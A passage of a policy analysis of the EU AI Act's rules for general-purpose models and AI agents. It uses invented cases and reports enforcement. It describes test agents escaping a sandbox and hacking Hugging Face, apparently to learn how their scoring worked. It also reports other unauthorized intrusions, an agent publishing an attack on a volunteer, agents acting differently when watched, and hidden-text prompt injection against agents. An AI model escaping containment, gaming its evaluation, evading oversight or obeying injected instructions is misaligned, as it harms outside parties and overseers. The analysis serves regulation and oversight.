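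Anna's company could still be strictly liable to him under national law. The 2019 experts found that strict liability rules vary widely in Europe. Some countries have broad rules for dangerous activities, while others limit strict liability to a few cases.

Elif's best claim is under equality law. If the program marked her down for her years at home with her children, this may be indirect discrimination against women. She doesn't have to prove the supermarket was at fault, and once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the supermarket must prove there was none. But the compensation may be small. In Germany, for example, an applicant who would not have got the job even without the discrimination can receive at most three months' pay, or €7,200 for a job that pays €2,400 a month.

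Her main problem is finding those facts. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count as evidence. The AILD's disclosure rules could have given her Clara's test results and the supermarket's logs, at least if the program had made the decision. Losing these rules matters more to her than to Ben, because the PLD has similar rules for his claim but doesn't cover hers.

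Felix's company depends mostly on its contract with the supplier. It can demand the money back from the recipient, but that won't help if the recipient has disappeared with it. The supplier may have limited its liability to, say, a year's fees. If those fees are €3,000, the company loses the other €77,000. The PLD's ban on such limits does not apply, because the directive does not cover this loss.

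Contracts could arguably handle this, because a company can compare suppliers, buy insurance and set the agent a payment limit of €5,000, whereas a pedestrian hit by a robot had no say in choosing it. The argument is weaker for a small furniture maker, which normally has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Strict liability would probably not have helped the furniture maker either, because such rules typically cover physical harm to people or property but not pure economic loss, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies observed.

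## How well does the AI Act cover general-purpose models?

Under the AI Act, the duties for an AI system depend largely on its intended purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. The same model can write a birthday poem, summarise a contract, rank job applicants or look for security holes in software. A toy manufacturer can list most of the ways a child might misuse a teddy bear, but no company can list most of the ways millions of people might misuse a language model.

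Suppose Clara's CV-screening program is a thin layer of software on top of a model she rents from a large AI company. She has to check the program for bias, but she has never seen the model's training data and can't change it. The AI company could change the data, but it hasn't built a hiring tool. A law that covered only systems with a specific purpose would leave Clara with duties she can't fulfil and the AI company with almost none. To avoid this, the legislature added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

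### How the models got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The national governments in the Council took up the subject first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that supplying a general-purpose system should not by itself bring a company under the Act. Whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would have all the duties. This fitted product law well, but it would have left Clara in the position just described.

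In May 2022 France, the next chair, instead proposed that general-purpose systems meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The Council kept this idea in its position of 6 December 2022, but left the details to a later Commission act. The Council also let providers avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success made regulating general-purpose models urgent in Parliament. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted developers of "foundation models" to have duties regardless of how customers used the models. They would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register each model before putting it on the market. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have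 to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The negotiations between Parliament and the Council nearly failed over the rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than models. France and Germany also had young AI companies to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The argument for regulating only applications has some force for a model that becomes dangerous only in a particular use, but not for faults such as biased training data, which affect the model before a customer rents it.

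The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, and the three governments got light duties for most models, with codes of practice as the main way for companies to show compliance. Stricter duties would apply only to the most capable models, so the negotiators needed a way to identify them.

### What Articles 51 to 56 require

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Engineers can estimate that number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is over the threshold,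 at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, while one with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens is under it, at 6 × 10^24.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will (Article 52). It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The remaining articles set out the duties:

- **All providers (Article 53)** must document the model for the authorities, give companies such as Clara's the information they need to build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.
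- **Providers outside the EU (Article 54)** must appoint a representative inside it.
- **Providers of models with systemic risk (Article 55)** must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.
- **Codes of practice (Article 56)** give companies a way to show that they meet these duties.

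The AI Act requires no CE mark or conformity assessment for general-purpose models. A company can release a model before the Commission has looked at it, but must then keep managing its risks for as long as people use it. The chapter on these models is therefore more like the Digital Services Act, which places continuing duties on large platforms, than like the rules for toys. This is probably the better design for software that changes every few weeks.

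The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

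A company that signs the third chapter writes a safety framework, tests each model against it before release, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must always examine four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, as Clara does with her hiring program, and that freedom is more worrying when the risk is a biological weapon.

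Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign any of it. Companies that don't sign still have all the same legal duties, but must show in another way that they meet them.

On 18 July 2025 the Commission then issued guidelines on whom the rules cover. Under the basic test, described in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper had set the threshold at 10^22. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions, which differ on several other points.

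Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins at the start of the main training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after the sale. This matters for accidents during testing. However, the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

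For the first year, nobody could enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order providers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes demands for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A company risks a fine just for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer.

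In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that he was responding to incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and that by October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. One of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*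 (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the AI Office's expert panel on 9 October that the requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The panel met that day for a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In November the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

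By early December, the Commission had announced nothing beyond asking questions. Four months is not long for an investigation, and a badly prepared fine might not survive in court. But the Commission also has few people for the job. An official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

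The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as how much computing power they used. The Office may get some information instead from whistleblowers and from companies that build on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a channel for each among the new tools. Clara could use the channel for companies if her supplier refused to tell her what she needs to know.

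### Does computing power measure danger?

The amount of computation used to train a model is only an indirect measure of the harm it could do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less training, so a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations today may be able to do more than a model above that threshold could in 2023. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions, even though many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer.

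The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models will cross it, and their providers will have to write risk reports about products far behind the frontier.

Defenders of the computation threshold can reply that it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. Computation also has an advantage over tests of danger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but may not discover what the model can do until months afterwards.

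The reply is fairly convincing, provided the Commission actually designates models below the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute as a first filter. A more serious problem is that a model can far exceed the threshold and still fall outside most of the rules because the company hasn't put it on the market.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. It switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

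*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on an examination of the records at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scoring worked. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May. After another alert on 27 June, staff decided the evaluation could continue.

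The victim was another company, which had bought nothing from OpenAI and had no say in the test. Product-safety law does little in such a case because it assumes that a product endangers people only after it leaves the factory. That is true of toys, so it makes sense that nobody regulates what a manufacturer does to a prototype in its own laboratory. Article 2(8) of the AI Act applies the same reasoning to AI by exempting research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

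Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that, for this reason, the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI's statements support his conclusion. OpenAI (2026) described one of the two models involved as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, and later attributed much of the activity to that model.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, although future ones may not be. The argument is easiest to make for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI distinguished it from the "pre-release" model, which suggests it was already on sale. If so, the exemption for testing before sale no longer covers it. OpenAI could answer that the version in the test, which had reduced safeguards, was never on sale. But under the Commission's guidelines, that version is still the same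 model at another point in its life cycle.

The internal prototype is a harder case. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides about models that companies use only themselves. The text of the Act supports both:

- The definition of a GPAI model leaves out models that developers use for research before placing them on the market, and recital 97 repeats this.
- The same recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
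- Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.
- The guidelines treat some internal use as placing on the market, namely if it is essential for a product or service the company supplies to others, or affects people's rights.

A recital can't override an article, so Article 2(8) probably prevails for a pure research model. That might change if the prototype came from the same main training run as one of OpenAI's products, or if OpenAI used the prototype to build its products. The table shows how the duties would have applied to each model.

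| Duty | GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was on the EU market | The internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Yes, and this test was part of that kind of work | Probably not, as there was no sale to prepare for |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, arguably including the risks of the test itself | Disputed, probably not |
| Keep the model and its infrastructure secure | Yes | Disputed, probably not |
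| Report serious incidents | Yes, if the consequences were serious enough | Disputed, probably not |
| Get approval before a dangerous test | No such duty | No such duty |

Even for a model on sale, it is unclear whether the break-in was a "serious incident". HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says this depends on the consequences. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody died, and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. Stolen personal data might have been enough, but a break-in that exposes only code and passwords does not fit the definition well.

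The Code of Practice is stricter. Its signatories, including OpenAI, promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. Herbosch notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The company also filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says it filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. A duty to report is also of little use when a company doesn't notice an incident, and OpenAI's own monitoring missed the wiki takeover, which outside researchers discovered.

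The timing also limits what the Commission can do about Hugging Face. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August. It can use the case to demand better containment from now on, though it would have a harder time punishing a breach that ended before then.

Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He suggests clarifying in the Code or in official guidance how companies must report incidents before release. EU rules for chemical plants offer another precedent, since a plant that stores large quantities of dangerous substances needs a plan for preventing major accidents even if it never sells those substances. The AI Act already has a similar rule, which requires a provider to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the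 training threshold. Security and reporting duties could begin at the same point.

Companies need to find out what their models can do before they release them, and Article 55 requires them to try. A duty to contain a dangerous test and report an escape would not stop a company from running the test. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have similar duties and still do research. A reasonable argument for leaving testing alone is that companies might run fewer experiments, or avoid the revealing ones, if every experiment brought paperwork and the risk of a fine, but this duty would apply only to dangerous tests and escapes.

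### A code without a standard

A company may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard would create a presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

OpenAI could follow the Code of Practice in full and still lose a case under the Act, but this is unlikely. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate and must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. It has also said it will focus on whether signatories keep those commitments. Meta, which declined to sign, has less certainty.

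A presumption of compliance might even make things worse, because the Code lets each company set its own limit for acceptable risk, and a company with the presumption could defend almost any limit. A formal standard would also be slow to write. At the usual pace, one that the Commission requested today would appear in 2032 and describe the models of 2026. The Code can change faster, though experts and companies would still have to agree on the new text.

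### Companies that change a model, and models anyone can change

Clara might train a model further on old job applications to make it better at reading CVs. Under the guidelines, she becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if her training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25. If she uses 10^21 operations, she is below the limit by a factor of 12,000.

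This spares small companies much pointless work, and Clara will still have the duties for a high-risk system when those begin. But a small change can be dangerous. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can take far less computation than teaching it a new language. A company that did only this would stay well below the one-third threshold and would not become a GPAI provider. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could treat such a case differently, but the company would have little reason to expect that.

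The problem is bigger for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Article 53 exempts their developers from the documentation duties if the licence is free and open and they don't charge for the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption is sensible for small models because anyone can inspect them, and it ends if the model has systemic risk.

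But the duties that apply after release don't work well once a model's weights are public. The Commission can't recall a file from 100,000 hard drives the way it can order OpenAI to switch off access to a model in the EU. The developer can't fix a fault in copies it doesn't control, or see who is misusing them. For an open model with systemic risk, the Act therefore relies almost entirely on the assessment before release.

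Open models also have safety benefits, as the Hugging Face case showed. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company had to use an open model on its own servers, HSF Kramer reports. A rule that kept the strongest open models off the market would have made that defence harder, and it would not have stopped the attack, which came from models that were not open.

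### Small harms in many places

Some harms appear only when many people use the same model. Suppose Elif sends 20 applications, and each employer independently has a 10% chance of shortlisting her. Her chance of getting at least one interview is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Now suppose all 20 employers use hiring tools built on the same model, which gives her the same score every time. Her chance falls to 10%. (The numbers are invented, and real employers would not all agree perfectly.)

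Each of those tools could pass its own tests. Clara checks her own tool and the supermarket watches its own applicants, but neither can see what happens at the other 19 companies. The model's provider is better placed to notice, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A slight bias against career breaks doesn't require advanced capabilities, so the provider can argue that it isn't a systemic risk.

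The definition also supports the other side, because it includes negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain". That describes Elif's problem rather well. The European Commission lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Code requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it fixes, but gives them more freedom to decide that such a risk isn't systemic. Unless the Commission or a court decides the matter, most signatories will probably concentrate on the four.

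Manipulation is one of the four, but it raises a similar difficulty. Since August 2026 chatbots have had to disclose that they are machines, but Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher, told Soares that AI can be persuasive "even when users know they're talking to a chatbot". A provider can test experimentally whether its model changes volunteers' minds. But if a chatbot with 100 million users moved one in 200 of them towards the same party, that would be 500,000 people, none of whom would have an incident to report.

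## How well does the AI Act cover AI agents?

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions using outside tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a bank account, with little human involvement. The AI Act doesn't mention agents, and highly capable ones appeared only after the legislature had drafted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a laboratory test, but companies also sell agents for office work. For these office agents, the Act's protection depends largely on what the seller says the agent is for.

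Suppose Greta runs a bakery in Graz and pays a small software company €30 a month for an assistant that answers her email and books appointments. The company built it on a model it rents from a large AI developer. Greta advertises a job, and 60 people apply by email, including Elif. Greta types one sentence asking the assistant to pick the best five and invite them to interviews. (The example is invented and, like Clara's, assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.)

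### The case that the Act is enough

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) finds that an agent meets every part of this definition. The reference to environments fits agents particularly well, because sending an email or paying a bill changes something outside the program.

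Nannini and colleagues think the legislature chose a technology-neutral definition so that it would not have to update the law whenever engineers developed a new design. That is a good reason not to write a separate law for agents. Such a law would need its own definition, and companies could design products that fell just outside it.

The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which states that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, so the model's developer has duties too. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also apply, whatever the agent's risk class.

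Several of the rules for high-risk systems fit agents well. Article 15 requires resilience against errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Article 14 requires that a person be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The Code of Practice, which covers models, calls for signatories to test them together with the tools an agent would use, and lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk.

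This argument is convincing for an agent that a company sells for a high-risk use. If Clara's hiring program also booked interviews and wrote to applicants, she would still have all her duties. But Articles 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, and most agents are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine types, most of which share a basic design. How the law treats an agent depends on the field it works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. The table shows five of the types.

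| Type of agent | What it might do | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Rank CVs, book interviews, draft rejections | Yes |
| Finance | Read invoices, trigger payments | Only if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Answer questions, pay refunds | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding | Write, test and release software | Not normally |
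| Sales | Find customers, write to them, run advertisements | Not normally |

The agent that sent €80,000 from Felix's company to the wrong account is therefore not high-risk. Greta's assistant does not fit into the table because it can do many different kinds of tasks.

### A purpose that changes with one sentence

Product-safety law assumes that a manufacturer knows what its product is for. Greta's assistant was for email and bookings until she asked it to choose between people, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Making the final choice herself would not change that classification. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

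The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) address what a multipurpose system is "intended" for, which the Act leaves open. If the seller presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't help if the advertising promotes the use it forbids. The result for Greta therefore depends on how the company sells the assistant.

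| How the company presents the assistant | Is it high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| It handles anything in your inbox | Yes, from the first sale | The company |
| It handles anything, but the terms of service exclude hiring | Probably yes, because the advertising contradicts the terms | The company |
| It handles email and bookings, with no mention of hiring | Unclear | Unclear |
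| It handles email and bookings, and every document excludes hiring | Not when sold, but perhaps once Greta uses it to shortlist | Perhaps Greta |

The third case is unclear because hiring may be only a foreseeable misuse. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. The Act requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse only if their system is already high-risk. So the company may not have to plan for its assistant being used in hiring, the one misuse that would make it dangerous to Elif.

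In the fourth case, Greta might become the provider of a high-risk AI system through a single request to the assistant. She would then need technical documentation, a risk management system, a conformity assessment and a CE mark before the assistant opened any applications. If her bakery has a turnover of €400,000, the maximum fine for not complying is €12,000. A court might well decide that a single request does not "modify the intended purpose", since the Act defines that purpose by what the provider intended. But then nobody would have the provider's duties, and Elif would have to rely on data protection and equality law.

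Neither result makes much sense. Greta can't document a model she has never seen. The company could help her, but the exclusion, which takes almost no effort to write, keeps it out of the high-risk rules and, under the Omnibus, also frees it from having to help.

Even if the law were clear, hardly anyone would notice that it applied. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever its purpose, tools or data access change, but Greta has no team and doesn't know there is anything to review. The software company could find her request in its records, but it has little reason to search customers' mail for job applications. The authorities have no entry in their database because nobody registered a hiring tool.

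Elif is unlikely to find out either. Employers must tell applicants if they use high-risk AI, but this only helps if they know they are using it. A separate duty, explained in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), has applied since August and covers agents that deal directly with people. Elif may therefore learn that a machine wrote to her, but not necessarily that it also ranked her 23rd out of 60.

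### Behaviour that drifts after the sale

A conformity assessment before sale is useful if the product will later behave roughly as it did in the tests. This is hard to ensure with agents, even if they learn nothing new, because their performance depends so much on where they work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business. In the first trial, in 2025, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

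Newer models are far more capable, but a good result in one office still doesn't guarantee a good result in another, where people may try harder to trick the agent. It can also be unclear what a good result is. Article 15 requires accuracy, which Gardhouse and colleagues say presupposes a standard for what is correct. A program that reads number plates has such a standard, but a shortlist of five out of 60 doesn't, since two sensible bakers would choose different people.

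Agents with memory add another problem, which engineers call behavioural drift. Suppose Greta turns down several applicants the assistant suggested, who happen to have career breaks, and the assistant stores her preferences. When it started, it would have shortlisted 8 out of 20 test applicants with career breaks. After six months, it shortlists 4 of the same 20, even though nobody has updated the software.

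This drift would require a new assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification", which depends largely on what the provider planned for. If the provider wrote in its assessment that the assistant learns its user's preferences, it can argue that it planned for the drift. But a plan that vague would cover almost any drift, so the provider would rarely have to reassess. If the plan instead listed the permitted changes in detail, the provider would have to know which change had occurred to tell whether the plan covered it.

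Often the provider won't know whether the ranking changed because of Greta's feedback, because the AI developer updated the model, or because the assistant began using a different tool to read CVs. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This is plausible, because a provider that can't explain how its system has changed can hardly show that the system still complies.

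This conclusion doesn't cover drift that a provider can trace, which the company could do by recording what the assistant remembers and running the same tests every month. If 50,000 customers each have an assistant with its own memory, testing every copy on 40 CVs means 2 million evaluations. At one cent each, that costs €20,000 a month, or 40 cents per customer, which is affordable for a product that costs €30. Privacy is a more awkward problem, because the copies contain customers' private correspondence. It may be easier to stop the assistant from using remembered preferences when it assesses people, in which case the law would make the product less adaptable but probably fairer.

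Gardhouse and colleagues find the same mismatch in the rules on fairness. A provider that uses sensitive data to check for bias must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. That works for a single check, but an agent that keeps changing needs repeated checks. The fundamental rights impact assessment is also periodic, and it doesn't cover private employers such as Greta.

They also object that the Act does little to make sure poorer or less skilled people benefit from agents, since its provisions on equal access are mostly voluntary. This describes the Act fairly but is a weaker criticism, because people don't generally expect product safety rules to determine who benefits from a product. Education or tax policy seems better suited to the problem.

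### A product without clear edges

A toy inspector can examine a whole teddy bear, but the company that tested Greta's assistant could not examine everything that affects what it does. The assistant's behavior depends on her inbox, her calendar, and any website it opens or program it contacts, and most of these have changed or appeared since the test.

This matters most for security. An applicant might hide text in a CV telling the software to rate the applicant highly. In Clara's program, this would at worst produce a wrong score. But Greta's assistant can also send email, so the hidden text could tell it to forward the other 59 applications to a stranger. Gardhouse and colleagues report a similar attack on Google's coding agent Antigravity, in which hidden instructions on a website led the agent to collect code and login details and send them out.

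One criticism of Article 15 is that the attacks it lists, such as tampering with training data, do not suit agents. That seems a little harsh, because the list includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and text hidden in an email to mislead an agent fits that description quite well. The larger gap is that Article 15 doesn't apply to an assistant that is not high-risk, even if it has access to the same mailbox as one that is.

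The assistant can also misuse information without any attacker. Suppose Elif once cancelled a cake order because she had to go to hospital. Her message is still in Greta's inbox, and the assistant might consider it when judging how reliable an employee she would be. Most people would find this wrong even though Elif sent Greta the information herself, because she sent it for a different purpose.

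The Act mostly leaves such problems to the GDPR. Its data rules, in Article 10, cover the datasets a provider uses to train and test a system, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent gathers much of its information later. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, so Greta may be breaking the law. But it also relies on people assessing in advance what data they will process, which is hard for Greta if the assistant decides which old messages to read.

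The Act is also weak on the outside tools that agents use. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, setting out the information and technical help the provider needs. This works for a company that buys a component and builds it in, but not for an agent that finds a CV-reading service on the web and uses it for 30 seconds. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act.

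The Commission has tried to deal with part of this problem in draft guidelines. According to WSGR Data Advisor, they treat several AI systems as one if each one's output influences a decision, for example when agents collect data for another system that decides. A company therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring tool into a reader, a scorer and a scheduler. But this doesn't settle who the provider is if the agents belong to different companies and first interact while carrying out a task.

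### What tests on a single agent miss

Some failures happen only when several agents work together or compete. Gardhouse and colleagues warn, for example, that an attacker who takes over one agent could use it to compromise other agents connected to it.

Agents can also cause problems when each one works as intended. Suppose a town has 120 restaurant tables and 40 people each want one for dinner. Each person's assistant reserves three tables to keep its user's options open. The town is now fully booked, so the next guest can't get a table even though 80 will stay empty. Testing any one assistant would reveal no fault, because each has served its user well.

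This example is invented, but Gardhouse and colleagues cite a real case in which pricing software at German petrol stations raised profit margins at drivers' expense. The Act has no procedure for testing a group of products from different companies. The Code of Practice recognises the risk, but *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) states that the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce it or on whether model providers are responsible for doing so.

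### Can Greta oversee each decision?

Clara's program fits the oversight rules in Article 14 quite well, because it produces a score and then waits for a recruiter. An agent continues to the next step without waiting, and there is not much point in using an agent if a person has to approve every step.

Suppose the assistant takes 300 small steps to read the applications, compare them, check the calendar and write the emails. If Greta needs 20 seconds to approve each step, she spends 100 minutes, almost as long as the two hours she would need to read all 60 applications herself at two minutes each. If she approves only the five invitations and 55 rejections, which she can't take back, she needs 20 minutes. Article 14 requires "appropriate and proportionate" oversight, so this would probably be enough, although Greta may stop reading carefully after the tenth rejection.

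Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that Article 14 relies on people being able to understand what an agent is doing in real time and to halt or reverse its actions, both of which may be impossible. A stop button only works if someone notices the problem in time, and an action can only be reversed if there is a safe earlier state to return to. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention Kiro, a coding agent that caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting a live Amazon system, which a stop button could not have restored.

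Their argument is strong for agents that act very quickly or in places where mistakes are permanent, but weaker for much office work, where a company can hold outgoing emails for an hour or require approval for payments above €500. Nannini and colleagues recommend putting such limits into ordinary software outside the model. If the assistant has no access to Greta's bank account, a manipulative email cannot trigger a payment from it.

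Such limits also help if an agent behaves differently when it expects to be watched, which Gardhouse and colleagues say recent research has found. Removing an agent's permission to do something solves that problem, while watching it more closely doesn't.

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires these to include the oversight measures. Gardhouse and colleagues also say that the Act doesn't require deployers to put these measures in place, but this reads the Act too narrowly. They are right, though, that much depends on how good the instructions are. An assistant sold for bookings will have no instructions on how to supervise its use in hiring.

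### Three roles and two supervisors

The Act divides responsibility among the model provider, the system provider and the deployer, which in Greta's case are the AI developer, the software company and the bakery. Greta knows the job in Graz but nothing about the model, and the developer, who knows the model best, has no knowledge of the job. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", in which each party has part of the information and nobody has a complete view of the risk.

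The Act tries to solve the problem by requiring the developer to help the company understand the model's capabilities and limits. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the developer can in practice say that the model performs well on many tasks and add a few general warnings, leaving the company with no good way to demand more.

The Act assigns no role to some people involved with AI agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in February 2026 an agent running on the OpenClaw software published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Someone who started such an agent as a hobby would not count as a deployer under the Act, because that term covers only professional use.

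Supervision is also divided between national market surveillance authorities, which oversee high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The original Act already gave the AI Office a role if the same company makes both the model and the system. The Omnibus added Article 75a. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it shifts responsibility for such systems to the AI Office and gives the office some of the powers of a market surveillance authority.

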